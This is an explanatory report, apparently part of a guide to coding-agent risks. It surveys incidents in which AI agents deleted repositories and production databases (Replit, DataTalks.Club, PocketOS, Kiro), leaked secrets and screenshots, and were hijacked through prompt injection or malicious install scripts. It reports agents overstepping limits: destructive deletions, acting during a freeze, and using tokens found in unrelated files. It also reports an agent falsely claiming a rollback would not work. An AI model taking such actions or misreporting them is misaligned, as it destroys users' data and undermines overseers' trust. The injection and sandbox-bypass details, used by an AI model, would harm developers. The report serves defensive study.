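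Running several agents in one folder adds to the risk, because one agent can discard what another has just written. *A Claude Code subagent wrote 25 posts into our working tree* (rulestack, 2026) describes a helper agent that added 25 drafts to a file. The agent that had started it then ran a git command that erased them all. Git was tracking the file, but nobody had committed the drafts.

A committed deletion is much less serious. The blog post *claude code ate my repo* describes ten Claude Code sessions sharing one repository and one staging area (the list of changes for the next commit). A commit in an unrelated session deleted 876 files that nobody had asked to remove. The previous commit still contains the files, and a pull request would show all 876 deletions.

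Agents also rewrite history, replacing existing commits with new ones. A force push then replaces the server's version of the branch too. In one report, Claude Code rewrote another contributor's pull-request branch and force-pushed it. The old commits usually survive for a while. GitHub's *Scaling Git’s garbage collection* (2022) explains that git keeps commits that are no longer on any branch until an automatic or manual cleanup removes them.

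That grace period can also be zero. In *How I recovered code that Claude lost*, a command for removing files from a project's history also ran the cleanup, so the old commits disappeared at once and the author's backup was useless. The best remaining record was Claude Code's session logs, which contain the agent's edits and the contents of files it read. The author spent a few hours guiding an agent through the logs and recovered most of the files, but not the git history.

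Deleting the `.git` folder removes both the local history and the means of repairing it. In one report from the study, Claude Code, running with the sandbox off, ran a deletion in the top folder of a repository instead of its build folder and destroyed `.git`, along with at least 76 unpushed commits. A second copy on the same disk is not much safer. Gemini deleted one user's backup of `.git` during a cleanup, and only a file system snapshot saved the history.

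Branch protection on the code host stops only a small part of this damage.

| What the agent does | What git can restore | Does branch protection stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Discards uncommitted work | Usually nothing | No |
| Rewrites commits on the laptop | The old commits, until cleanup or from a pushed copy | No |
| Force-pushes to a protected branch | The old commits, from any copy that still has them | Yes, unless the login is exempt |
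| Force-pushes to an unprotected branch | The old commits, from any copy that still has them | No |
| Deletes the local `.git` folder | Only what someone has pushed | No |
| Commits the deletion of tracked files | All of them, from the previous commit | Only the merge, if it requires review |

The rules apply when a change reaches the server, so they can't prevent anything that happens on the laptop. They keep the server's copy of the main branch intact, which a developer needs after losing a local `.git` folder. But an agent's unfinished work is usually on a separate branch that the rules don't cover, as with the contributor's pull request.

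Having git record every file an agent can reach would not solve the problem either. Zhong and colleagues point out that git would have to scan all those files for changes and process and store a copy of each changed file. The agent could also still delete the record, they note. Partly for these reasons, they built a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them.

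## What can an agent read or send before review?

An agent reading a file is harder to notice than an agent deleting one, because reading leaves the file unchanged. In the payment session, the agent first opened `.env`, which holds the database password and the payment provider's key, and the pull request would not show this.

Secret leaks make up 17% of the harmful cases in the study by Zhong and colleagues, who note that "a leaked credential cannot be unread." A team can replace a leaked key, but only if someone knows about the leak. In 8% of the cases, the user never noticed the harm. These were typically credential thefts, and they are on record only because security researchers reported them.

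### Where the secrets are

A developer's laptop stores many secrets so that tools can log in without prompting each time. Projects keep passwords and keys in environment files such as `.env`. Programs load these values into environment variables, which any command started from the same shell can list. A hidden folder in the home directory holds SSH keys, which give access to servers and code hosts. Command-line tools for cloud providers save their logins elsewhere in the same directory. The shell's history file keeps old commands, including any passwords typed into them. The coding agent also has its own login to the model provider, and often tokens for GitHub and other services.

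A coding agent normally runs with the developer's own permissions, so it can read the same secrets that malware looks for. Socket's *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* reports that one attack in 2025 took GitHub and npm tokens, SSH keys, secrets from `.env` files and cryptocurrency wallets. Trent's *From Compromised Package to Cloud Breach* (2026) describes a later wave that looked for specific environment variables, such as those holding GitHub tokens and Amazon cloud keys.

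Agents also create a new store of secrets in the files they leave on a machine. SpecterOps' *Blacklight* (2026) introduces a tool that maps these files for Codex, Claude Code, Cursor and Antigravity CLI. They are often readable with the user's ordinary access. One developer rebuilt most of a lost project from the file contents in Claude Code's session logs. But if an agent has read a password file, its log may hold a second copy of the passwords where few people would think to look.

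Harness rules do little to stop an agent from reading a file in the first place. Zhong and colleagues compared six harnesses and found that none required approval by default before its built-in tools read a file inside the project, where `.env` usually sits. For files outside the project, Gemini and Copilot blocked the read, Cursor allowed it and the other three required approval. The study also cites five reports in which an agent could use `cat` in the shell to read a file that a built-in tool had refused to open.

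Often the agent is looking for something it needs. One agent in the study searched a user's entire home directory for a file that was supposed to be in the project. The blogger Roleke complains that agents tend to read `.env` even when the prompt has nothing to do with it. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026), published by TechRadar, describes an assistant that couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it read all the environment variables on the machine and leaked live passwords. That account relies at least partly on the assistant's own confession, which is weak evidence about why it happened. But one would expect a program that keeps trying until the task works to search more widely after a narrow search fails. The agent that deleted PocketOS's production database had similarly found its token in an unrelated file.

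### One key, step by step

Suppose the agent in the payment session prints `.env` to the terminal. The harness includes the output in its next query to the model. If the model runs on a provider's servers, that query sends the payment key there before the agent has done anything with it. A team that uses a hosted model has accepted that its source code goes to the provider, but it may not have considered that its production passwords can go there too.

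The harness may also write the output to its session log. The log remains after the session ends and can end up elsewhere, for example in a backup or attached to a bug report.

Once the key is in the prompt, the agent can repeat it anywhere it can write. It may send the key to the payment provider, which is what the key is for, but it may also put the key in a pull request comment or a test file. If the agent commits the test file, the key stays in git's history even if a later commit removes it from the file.

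Secret scanning looks for text in the format of a known type of key. A team can run it on the laptop before a commit, on the code host when a push arrives, or across whole repositories later. The scan at push is probably the most useful, because it can block the commits before other people can fetch them, and the agent can't easily turn it off. But it runs only after the key has been committed, and it doesn't catch keys the agent sends by routes other than a push.

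| Where the key goes | Does a scan at push see it? |
|---|---|
| The prompt sent to the model provider | No |
| The session log on the laptop | No |
| A request to an outside server | No |
| A comment on a pull request | No, though a later scan of comments might |
| A commit pushed to the company's repository | Yes, if the scanner recognizes the key's format |
| A commit pushed to a personal repository | Only if scanning is on there |
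| A screenshot that shows the key | No, because scanners search text |

Statistics on leaked secrets are incomplete in the same way. *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (OECD, 2026) reports that the security company GitGuardian counted nearly 29 million exposed secrets in 2025, up 34% in a year, and found that AI-assisted commits on public GitHub leaked secrets at about twice the human rate. This doesn't show that the tools caused the difference, since people who rely on agents may also be less experienced or start more new projects. A count of commits also leaves out keys that went into a prompt, a log or a network request, so it doesn't measure how much agents disclose overall.

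### Screenshots in public repositories

*PixelLeak*, published by the security company Glow in September 2026, describes the largest reported case of agents publishing private material. Developers at over 300 organizations had published more than 13,000 internal images in more than 900 GitHub repositories through their coding agents. Some showed customer billing records and unreleased features. Glow says the organizations include one of the world's largest technology companies and a frontier AI lab, but it does not name them.

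The leaks began when developers who had changed how a screen looked asked their agents to attach before-and-after screenshots for the reviewers. GitHub's image upload for pull requests worked only in a web browser, but the agents worked from the command line. GitHub also could not display images in the pull request if they were saved in the private repository. So the agents put the images in a public repository and linked to them.

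Glow reproduced this with Claude Code and the Opus 5 model on a version of Minesweeper. The developer asked for a new header color and wanted to see the result. The agent worked out that reviewers would see broken images if it used the private repository, so it created a public one for two screenshots. In the passage of its reasoning that Glow published, the agent considered whether the images would load and whether the project would stay free of extra files, but not who else could see the screenshots.

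At one manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, an agent verified a fix to an internal billing screen and then posted a utility company's billing records from the developer's personal account. In roughly a third of the organizations, developers used gitshot, an open-source program that uploads screenshots for reviewers to see, and some agents had found it on their own. At a software vendor, agents working for several engineers began publishing screenshots in early July. Within a week, more than a dozen agents had saved the method as a skill, a set of reusable instructions. They went on to upload over a thousand images and recordings.

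These leaks happened because of code review, which was poorly suited to catching them. The images were public before a reviewer opened the pull request, and they loaded correctly, so the reviewer had little reason to check where they were stored. The companies' security teams were no better able to catch the leaks, because in 93% of cases the images were in a repository that an employee had created under their own username, where the rules a company sets for its GitHub organization don't apply.

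All the counts come from Glow, which sells security software for the laptops where these agents run. Outsiders can't check them without the names of the organizations. The total probably mixes serious exposures with trivial ones, such as pictures of menus and buttons. The mechanism is easier to believe, since the browser-only upload was a real limitation and the lab test led to the same workaround. But a demonstration on a toy project is weak evidence of how often agents do this.

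GitHub (2026) removed the original obstacle on September 1, when version 2.99.0 of its command-line tool added an option to attach images and videos to pull requests, issues and comments. The release was not a response to Glow's notices to organizations, which began on September 9. The option may do more than any warning, because an agent with an easy private route has less reason to invent a public one. However, it does not yet work on GitHub Enterprise Server, the version that companies host themselves. Agents that saved the old method as a skill may also keep using that method.

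To find images already online, Glow advises companies to search the personal accounts of people who commit to their private repositories, including former employees. The search has to cover releases as well as files, because images attached to a release do not appear in the file listing. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, also reports advice to stop agents from working unattended and to let the security team control the setting that allows it. An approval prompt could work fairly well, because a command that creates a public repository is much easier to judge than a build command. However, a tool like gitshot can create a public repository without showing that in the command.

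### Installing a package runs its code

Agents often install packages, usually to get a build or a test working. An install script has the same permissions as whoever started the installation, so it can read secrets on the machine and send them elsewhere before the pull request contains any code. Cancelling the installation may not prevent this. Trent cites the security company Qualys's analysis of an attack on 639 package versions, in which the malware stole credentials even when someone cancelled after the script had started.

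Version 12 of npm blocks dependencies' install scripts by default, but some configuration files can also start commands. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* describes a worm that planted the same launcher in seven kinds of configuration file, for tools including Claude Code, Cursor and npm. Some of these files take effect as soon as a developer opens the folder.

The attack on Nx, a build tool with about 6 million installs a week, shows what a malicious install script can do on a machine that has coding agents. According to the maintainers' account, *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025), an attacker used a flaw in the project's CI setup on August 26, 2025, to steal the token for publishing Nx packages. The attacker then published malicious versions, which stayed available for four hours. Their install script searched the user's machine for sensitive data, tried to use local AI tools such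 as Claude and Gemini, and used GitHub's command-line tool to upload the results to a public GitHub repository. These repositories appeared under the victims' own accounts, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-10894* (2025).

According to The Hacker News (2025), the script started the agents with options that turn off their permission checks. Approval prompts can restrain an agent that a developer is using, but keeping them on would not have restrained the agents this script started, because the program that starts an agent chooses its options.

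It is less clear how much the agents contributed. The maintainers wrote only that the script "attempted" to use them, and the script could search the disk without their help. The attack would have been serious even on a laptop with no agent installed. An agent gives the attacker a ready-made search tool that can follow a plain-language description of what to look for, so the attacker needs to write less code.

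The stolen data stayed public for longer than the packages did. Kaspersky's *Serious NX build compromise* says the first malicious version appeared at 22:32 UTC and GitHub made the leaked repositories private at 9:05 the next morning, more than ten hours later. By then thousands of these repositories had appeared. Making them private could not remove any copies already made, so anyone affected had to replace their credentials.

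The Nx team replaced its stored publishing token with npm's Trusted Publishing, which ties each release to the project's own pipeline. A person must also approve every release with a second login factor. The malicious versions lacked provenance, a signed record of the pipeline that built a package. That was how the team recognized them, but npm had still let people install them.

Provenance gives limited protection to people who install packages. A provenance record shows where a package came from, but an attacker who controls the pipeline can produce a genuine record. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) and Endor Labs' *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm* each describe a compromised package with valid provenance. The package in the Endor Labs report had three separate ways to run during installation.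 *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, October 2026) describes a weakness in the publishing system itself.

Developers can do more about what a malicious script would find. Strumpflohner recommends using credential managers instead of plain-text keys in configuration files, and regularly checking what is stored on the machine. These steps also limit what an agent can read during an ordinary search.

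### How planted text turns reading into sending

Prompt injection lets an attacker use an agent's access without installing anything. The attacker can plant instructions in an issue, a comment or a web page. The harness puts that text into the same prompt as the user's request, and the model cannot reliably distinguish material it should examine from instructions it should follow. If the model follows the planted instructions, the agent may look up a secret with the developer's permissions and write it somewhere the attacker can see.

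The attack needs untrusted text, access to private data and a way to send that data out. The programmer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta", according to *Coding Agent Security*, a survey by kenhuangus. Removing any one of the three prevents the disclosure. It is hard to keep untrusted text from an agent whose job includes reading bug reports, so it is usually better to limit the agent's access to secrets or its outgoing connections.

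An agent can leak secrets through the same channels it uses for ordinary work. OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* describes a test in which Aonan Guan and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University put an instruction in the title of a pull request, and Anthropic's automated security reviewer posted its own API key as a comment. The same approach worked on Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. The researchers didn't need their own server to receive the key, because GitHub displayed it. kenhuangus describes a demonstration against the same three companies' tools in which the agent committed information about the machine to a new pull request. This would have looked like a normal `git push` to a firewall that checks for unusual destinations.

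Private source code can leak this way too. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported that researchers had tricked GitHub's AI agent into disclosing the contents of private repositories. The agent's permission to read several repositories was enough, without a password.

These were all demonstrations by researchers, and prompt injection appears in a minority of known incidents. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, found no attacker in 62 of 72 incidents that caused real-world harm. Their sample may undercount theft, since people usually don't notice a copied key as they would a deleted database. Still, a team that defends only against planted instructions would miss cases like PixelLeak, where every instruction came from the developer.

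### What the network settings stop

An egress control is a rule outside the agent that limits which destinations the agent can contact. It works whether a secret leaks through an attack or a mistake. The main agents differ in how much egress control they provide by default.

Codex has the clearest separation between work done with and without network access. According to kenhuangus, whose survey was sponsored by a seller of access controls for agents, Codex runs a setup phase with network access and then an agent phase without it. A project can therefore download its packages before the agent starts work, and an agent that later reads a key can't send it to an arbitrary server from the shell. But a malicious install script would run during setup, when the network is available. On a developer's own machine, MCP servers also remain outside Codex's sandbox and can contact whatever their own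 rules allow.

According to kenhuangus, Claude Code and Cursor typically run with the developer's full shell access. A command in that shell can reach any server the developer can. Claude Code has a sandbox that can restrict network traffic, but Zhong and colleagues list it as opt-in. They list Cursor's sandbox as on by default for shell commands, with an offer to rerun a command outside the sandbox if it fails inside. Accepting that offer would remove any network limit that depends on the sandbox. Their comparison covers file access, so it doesn't establish that Cursor blocks network traffic by default.

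A network block may not work even when it is turned on. Guan found that a setting meant to stop all outgoing traffic in the software behind Claude Code's sandbox instead allowed all of it. A second flaw, in how the sandbox read server names, affected Claude Code versions 2.0.24 through 2.1.89. Anthropic fixed both without a security advisory, according to kenhuangus, so users had no easy way to learn that they had been exposed. A team can test its network rules by having the agent's shell request a page that they should block.

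GitHub's cloud agent has to read issues and push commits on GitHub, so a rule that blocked GitHub would stop it from working. The same applies in practice to any local agent that opens pull requests. The data in PixelLeak, the Nx uploads and the API key in Guan's test all ended up on GitHub, so a list of approved destinations that included GitHub would have let all of it through. Stopping these leaks requires limiting what the login can do. A token that can push to one private repository but cannot create new ones would have blocked the public screenshot repositories, though not a key posted as a comment where outsiders can read it.

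## How do agents change production without a merge?

In the pull-request workflow, a deployment job uses a credential to log in to the cloud provider and apply the change to production (the servers and databases that customers use). Any other program with an equally powerful credential can make the same change without a commit, and developers often have one on their laptops.

### One credential and one command

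Cloud providers let programs manage servers, storage and databases through an application programming interface (API), a set of requests that the provider's servers accept. Each request names an operation and includes a token, and the provider carries out the operation if the token is valid and permits it. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* describes the hosting company Railway's API this way and notes that deployment scripts rely on it. Because an unattended script can't wait for someone to confirm an operation, an API may leave out the confirmation that a website would show.

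A coding agent can send the same request from a shell, and the provider will process it like any other. Branch protection and GitHub's deployment approvals don't apply to it.

Databases work much the same way. A connection string contains the address, username and password, and a program that has it can send `DROP TABLE` directly to the database. Infrastructure tools such as Terraform turn one command into many requests, so `terraform destroy` can remove a whole company's servers, network and databases.

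### Replit and SaaStr

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was testing Replit's coding agent. Fortune quotes a post in which Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database. Replit supplies both the agent and the platform that runs the finished app, so the agent did not have to search for a key.

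The deletion happened during a "code and action freeze" that was supposed to prevent any change to production. It removed records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Blocking merges can enforce a code freeze, but it would not have prevented this deletion, because the agent changed the database directly. The freeze seems to have been only an instruction to the agent, with no database control to block the command.

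The agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data anyway. He later told Fortune that he should have challenged what the agent told him about the loss. After a loss, it makes sense to check the backups before believing what the agent says about them. The agent also said that it had panicked when its queries came back empty, but this is weak evidence of why it acted.

Masad announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback and a planning-only mode. The separation probably matters most, because it removes the agent's access to production, while the planning-only mode protects the data only when someone has switched it on.

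### DataTalks.Club

The Terraform deletion mentioned earlier happened to Alexey Grigorev, who runs the learning community DataTalks.Club. *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (Grigorev, 2026) describes using Claude Code to move another website to Amazon Web Services (AWS). Claude advised keeping the new site separate, but Grigorev added it to the Terraform setup that already ran the DataTalks.Club course platform, to save $5 to $10 a month. The agent therefore had access to both.

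Terraform keeps a state file, which lists the real resources it manages. If the file is missing, Terraform assumes that nothing exists yet. On the evening of February 26, 2026, this led to the deletion in four steps:

1. The agent ran Terraform on a new laptop, while the state file was still on the old one. Terraform began to create a second copy of the infrastructure.
2. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the run and told the agent to delete only the duplicates, using AWS's command-line tool.
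3. During the cleanup, Grigorev copied the Terraform folder from the old computer so that the agent could compare the two sets of resources. The agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the production resources.
4. The agent then switched to `terraform destroy`, explaining that it would be cleaner to remove the resources with the tool that had created them. This sounded logical to Grigorev, who let it run.

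The command deleted the course platform's database, network and servers. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries, and its automated snapshots disappeared with it. Terraform normally lists what it will destroy and waits for a "yes". The list would have included the production database, but according to Grigorev's timeline, the command ran with automatic approval.

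Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a small setup mistake on the new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but the agent could delete production through Terraform only after it had the old state file. That file was accurate, and Terraform destroyed exactly what it listed. Grigorev has since moved the state file to shared storage and calls this the most important fix. It should prevent the confusion that made a cleanup necessary, but it would not stop another `terraform destroy`. Deletion protection, an AWS setting that blocks deletion of a database until someone turns the setting off, would have saved the database even with the wrong state file in place.

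Grigorev saw no snapshots in the AWS console, so he upgraded to a support plan that adds about 10% to the cloud bill. AWS staff found a snapshot that he could not see, in which one table had 1,943,200 rows, and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

Grigorev has now turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS and keeps backups that Terraform does not manage. Every night an automated job restores the latest backup to a new database and runs a query on it, which would reveal a backup that exists but doesn't work. Few small projects go this far. Grigorev also no longer lets agents run Terraform commands. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev says access boundaries matter more than trying to block every dangerous command. The February session supports this view, since the agent started deleting with one tool and finished with another.

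### PocketOS

PocketOS makes reservation and payment software for car rental companies. On April 24, 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a test copy of the system. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a Railway volume, the disk that stores a database's files. The company's founder, Jer Crane, published an account of the incident the next day, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

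The agent needed a token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane did not know that it could also delete volumes. The agent sent a single `volumeDelete` request, which deleted a production volume and its backups in nine seconds.

Railway already kept volumes deleted through its website for 48 hours so that customers could undo a mistake, but it did not do this for volumes deleted through its API. Railway staff knew about the difference. Another customer had lost a volume on April 13, and an employee replied in the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent.

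PocketOS also had written safety rules. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent quoted a rule against running destructive git commands unless the user requests them, and said it had violated every principle it was given. The quoted rule did not strictly cover deleting a volume, which is not a git command, though Crane treats the agent's answer as a confession. Someone writing such rules would have to anticipate every way of losing data.

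Crane and Railway disagree on several points.

| Question | Crane, April 25 | Abdelwahab, for Railway, soon afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Could PocketOS have limited the token? | No, every Railway token had full powers | Yes, to one workspace, project or environment, but this token covered the whole account |
| Where were the backups? | On the deleted volume | The customer's backups looked unavailable, but Railway also keeps disaster backups offsite |
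| What data came back? | A three-month-old backup, with later records missing | All of it |

Each side is partly right about tokens. If Railway's description is right, a token limited to staging should not have been able to delete the production volume. But except for third-party app logins, the limits Abdelwahab lists restrict where a token works, not which operations it can perform, so PocketOS apparently could not have made an ordinary token that only managed domains. Abdelwahab also concedes that Railway's setup process did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest route produced a token with too much access.

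The two accounts of the recovery describe different moments. On Saturday, PocketOS was running on the old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the rest of the data. Railway recovered it soon afterwards. Abdelwahab reported the recovery about a day after Crane's post began to spread, and Tom's Hardware also reported it.

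Some summaries are out of date. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry dated April 27, lists significant data loss and a 30-hour outage. The 30 hours appear to be how long Crane had been waiting for an answer about recovery, since customers were already working from the old backup by then. PocketOS most likely lost little or none of its original database permanently, but the claim that "all their data" was recovered comes from Railway, which has an interest in making it. Either way, the deletion disrupted rental companies, which had customers arriving on Saturday morning to collect cars and no record of who they were.

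Railway changed its API within about a week. Its *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated May 1, says volume deletions through the API now also wait 48 hours. According to Abdelwahab, Railway also delays the deletion of backups and plans to make each token's scope clearer. The waiting period is a good fix because it applies regardless of which program sends the request or where the token came from. It helps only if someone notices the deletion within two days, which is likely for a busy production database but less likely for an archive.

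Railway also wants agents to use its MCP server, which has a fixed set of tools and short-lived tokens for projects the user selects. This keeps long-lived tokens off the disk, where the PocketOS agent found one. An agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong project, so Abdelwahab's claim that this setup makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong.

### A production database in place of a test one

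The July 2026 loss involving Claude Opus 5 and Prisma happened on a personal project. According to the AI Incident Database, the developer wanted the agent to repair the project's database structure on its own and gave it access to the live database, hosted by Supabase. The agent then made the mistake described earlier, giving Prisma the live database's address for the disposable shadow database.

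The developer had supplied the credential, so the agent did not have to look for one. The hosting arrangement also made the mistake easier. Madden explains that Prisma usually creates and deletes the shadow database itself, but many hosting companies don't allow this, so the user has to provide its address by hand.

In August 2025, eleven months before the loss, Prisma (2025) announced that its command-line tool could detect when Claude Code, Cursor or several other agents were running it. If one of them tried `prisma migrate reset --force`, which wipes the database, the tool would prompt for explicit confirmation. The loss came through a different command, `prisma migrate diff`, so the check did not prevent it.

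The developer got most of the content back. Madden's post, published two days after the loss, presents Prisma 8 as the remedy. This version has no reset command or shadow database. It plans a change by comparing two descriptions of the database's structure, without connecting to any database. Each database also stores a marker showing its structure's version, and a migration won't run if the marker doesn't match the migration's starting point.

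This is a better design than another warning because it leaves no field where an agent could enter the wrong address. It protects only projects that upgrade to Prisma 8, which still lacks some features of the previous version. Madden also admits that no tool can stop a program that has the database password from connecting directly and running any command. Prisma plans a service that would run migrations remotely, so that neither the developer nor the agent would need that password.

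Other companies' agents have reportedly caused similar losses. In the forum post *Critical Bug Report*, a user of Google's Antigravity with Gemini 3.1 Pro describes trying to fix an administrator login and finding the whole Supabase database wiped. The agent said it had deleted the tables while resetting a password. The agent is the only source for that explanation, but the user had to restore the data by hand.

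### The AWS outage and Kiro

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon uses internally and sells. In mid-December 2025, Amazon engineers let it make changes to an AWS system, and the system went down. The Financial Times reported this from four people familiar with the matter, according to GeekWire. The four sources said Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve issues without human intervention, and called the resulting outages "small but entirely foreseeable."

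Amazon published a rebuttal attributing the disruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The company said that someone had misconfigured a role, a set of permissions that a person or program can take on, and that any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same result. The disruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customers contacted the company about it. The Standard quotes an email to Reuters in which an AWS spokesperson also called the event brief.

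The Financial Times also reported that AI tools had been involved in a second recent outage. In a statement, Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

The accounts of the December outage conflict less than their tone suggests. Amazon does not deny in its statement that Kiro deleted and recreated the environment. A role with too many permissions would explain why Kiro was able to do that, and the newspaper's sources describe why it happened that day. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have made the same mistake, but it does not address whether a person would have been less likely to choose deletion as a repair. Both accounts are also limited as evidence, because the newspaper's sources are anonymous and Amazon, which sells Kiro, had reasons to keep the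 blame away from it. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon's leadership had also set a goal for 80% of its developers to use AI coding tools weekly.

Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production. The change makes sense under either explanation, because a second person must now approve before a role with broad permissions can be used on a live system. It also suggests that engineers using Kiro could previously get that access without a colleague's approval.

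### A $2,400 cloud bill

An agent can also cause harm in production by creating resources. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a developer who asked Claude Code to set up cloud infrastructure on Microsoft's Azure for a 35-megabyte development dataset. The agent had a login that could create paid resources. It chose an enterprise-grade database at $375 a month and added duplicate hosting and storage accounts. It did not check the size of the data, the prices or what already existed, and it did not warn the developer about the cost.

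The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for an environment that should have cost about $30. The database accounted for $2,250 of the bill. There had been no error or outage to prompt anyone to look earlier.

Code review might have missed the cost even if the setup had gone through a pull request. A configuration file names a type of database but usually not its monthly price, so a reviewer would need to know the prices. A budget alert, which sends a message when spending passes a chosen amount, would have caught the problem within weeks.

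The study rates this case as critical, its highest severity level, alongside the deletion of 3,000 lines of working code. That rating seems too high for most companies. Of the 547 safety failures the researchers confirmed in GitHub issues for coding tools, only two involved creating excessive cloud resources, while 134 involved destructive operations. The real difference may be smaller, because people who don't realize they are overpaying don't file bug reports.

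### METR's agent dashboard

In March 2026, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models' capabilities and risks, was running agents on a personal cloud server and managing them through a web dashboard. The dashboard was "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI system had written it with little human checking of the code. The researcher intended it to be reachable from the internet, but only after a Google login.

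The server held an API key for METR's account with an AI company. According to METR (2026), the dashboard had a fail-open flaw, which let people in when the login check failed, so it was open to anyone for several days. METR suspects that the attackers found it by searching newly registered websites for names related to AI agents. They got the key by asking one of the agents for it.

Over the next three weeks, the attackers used about $600,000 worth of model access. The AI company had donated the credits, so METR did not lose that money. METR says it didn't notice sooner because its staff were used to heavy usage and frequent false errors from large evaluations, and its internal dashboard didn't show everyone when requests were hitting usage limits. It also says that the donated credits had no built-in limit and that it could not set a spending limit on this kind of key at the time.

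After tracing the usage to the server, METR revoked the researcher's access and replaced every credential on the machine. It now requires a security review before researchers put applications on the public internet, and it has added spending alerts to keys where possible. METR's account is fairly persuasive because most of it embarrasses METR and because an outside security firm validated the findings.

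As a precaution, the researcher had no access to sensitive data or unreleased models, so the stolen key gave access only to models that the public could already use. METR believes the attackers got nothing else.

This case differs from the others because the agent-written code caused the harm after it went live, and reviewers normally examine code. A colleague reading the login code might have seen the flaw. But the researcher could deploy the dashboard on a personal server without a pull request, so the code didn't go through METR's ordinary checks.

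### Which check would have stopped each case

The table lists the most direct remedy for each case, which is not always the one the company adopted.

| Case | What would have stopped it | What would have limited the harm | Was this ordinary practice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | A development login that could not reach production | A tested rollback, which did work | Yes |
| DataTalks.Club | Deletion protection, or a separate Terraform setup for the new site | Backups outside Terraform | Yes |
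| PocketOS | A token limited to staging | Delayed deletion, or recent backups with another provider | Partly, because the token's reach was unclear |
| July 2026 database loss | No production password for the agent | A recent backup held elsewhere | Yes |
| Kiro | A narrower role, or a colleague's approval for access | A narrower role would have limited this too | Yes |
| Cloud bill | A price check before creating the resources | A budget alert | Yes |
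| METR | A security review before the dashboard went online | A spending limit or alert on the key | Partly, because this key could not have a limit |

Separate credentials would have prevented all four database losses, and teams had reasons to use them long before coding agents existed, because developers also mistype addresses and run commands in the wrong window. The PocketOS case is the hardest to blame on poor practice. Crane had a token that seemed to be for a minor purpose, and would have had to study Railway's permissions to learn otherwise. Railway was therefore better placed than its customer to prevent the loss.

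Deletion protection depends partly on credentials too. Grigorev notes that anyone with enough access can switch it off from the command line, and an agent might do so to finish a cleanup. It works best when the agent's login can't change the setting. Even if the login could change it, deletion protection would probably have been enough at DataTalks.Club. The agent there was trying to remove duplicates, and a refusal would have given Grigorev a chance to see that the command had reached the production database.

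Backups held elsewhere can shorten an outage, though not prevent it, and they save the owner from having to rely on someone else's goodwill. DataTalks.Club and PocketOS both recovered their data from copies they couldn't see and hadn't known they could count on. With a daily copy at a second provider, PocketOS could have restored Thursday's bookings on Friday evening and been missing about a day of records that weekend instead of three months.

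## When do CI and review run but miss the action?

Some agent actions go through a pull request and still get past its checks, unlike the production database deletions, which happened without one. CI can run code before anyone has read it, and an agent can weaken the tests or switch off the rules that would block its change. An approval can also cover only part of the job it allows to run, or come from an agent using a person's account.

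### CI runs code before anyone reads it

CI tests a change by running it, so the proposed code runs on a CI server before review. This is usually harmless, because the server is temporary and holds only a copy of the project. It becomes dangerous when the CI job also has secrets, such as a cloud login or a token for publishing packages, because any code in the job may be able to use them.

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, calls the deliberate version of this "poisoned pipeline execution". An attacker can change either the file that defines the CI job or something that file uses, such as a test script. Either way, the attacker's code runs in a job that has valuable credentials.

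An agent can cause similar harm by mistake. Suppose the agent in the payment session writes a test that begins by emptying a table. If the CI job's settings point to the production database, pushing the branch runs the test and empties the table there. A reviewer might spot the problem in the test, but only after CI has run it.

GitHub's main protections for CI guard against outside contributors. By default, a maintainer of a public repository must approve CI runs for a newcomer's pull request, and runs from an outsider's fork normally get no secrets. One exception is the `pull_request_target` trigger, which gives the job secrets and is unsafe if the job runs the proposed code. A coding agent usually pushes to the team's own repository with a developer's login, so neither protection applies.

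A protected environment, such as the "production" one described earlier, is the more useful setting for an agent's changes. If a team stores its production credentials only there, the jobs that test pull requests run without them. But until a fix in December 2025, GitHub could check the wrong branch when enforcing limits on which branches may deploy to such an environment, as Hossen (2026) notes in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*.

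### Agents can weaken their own tests

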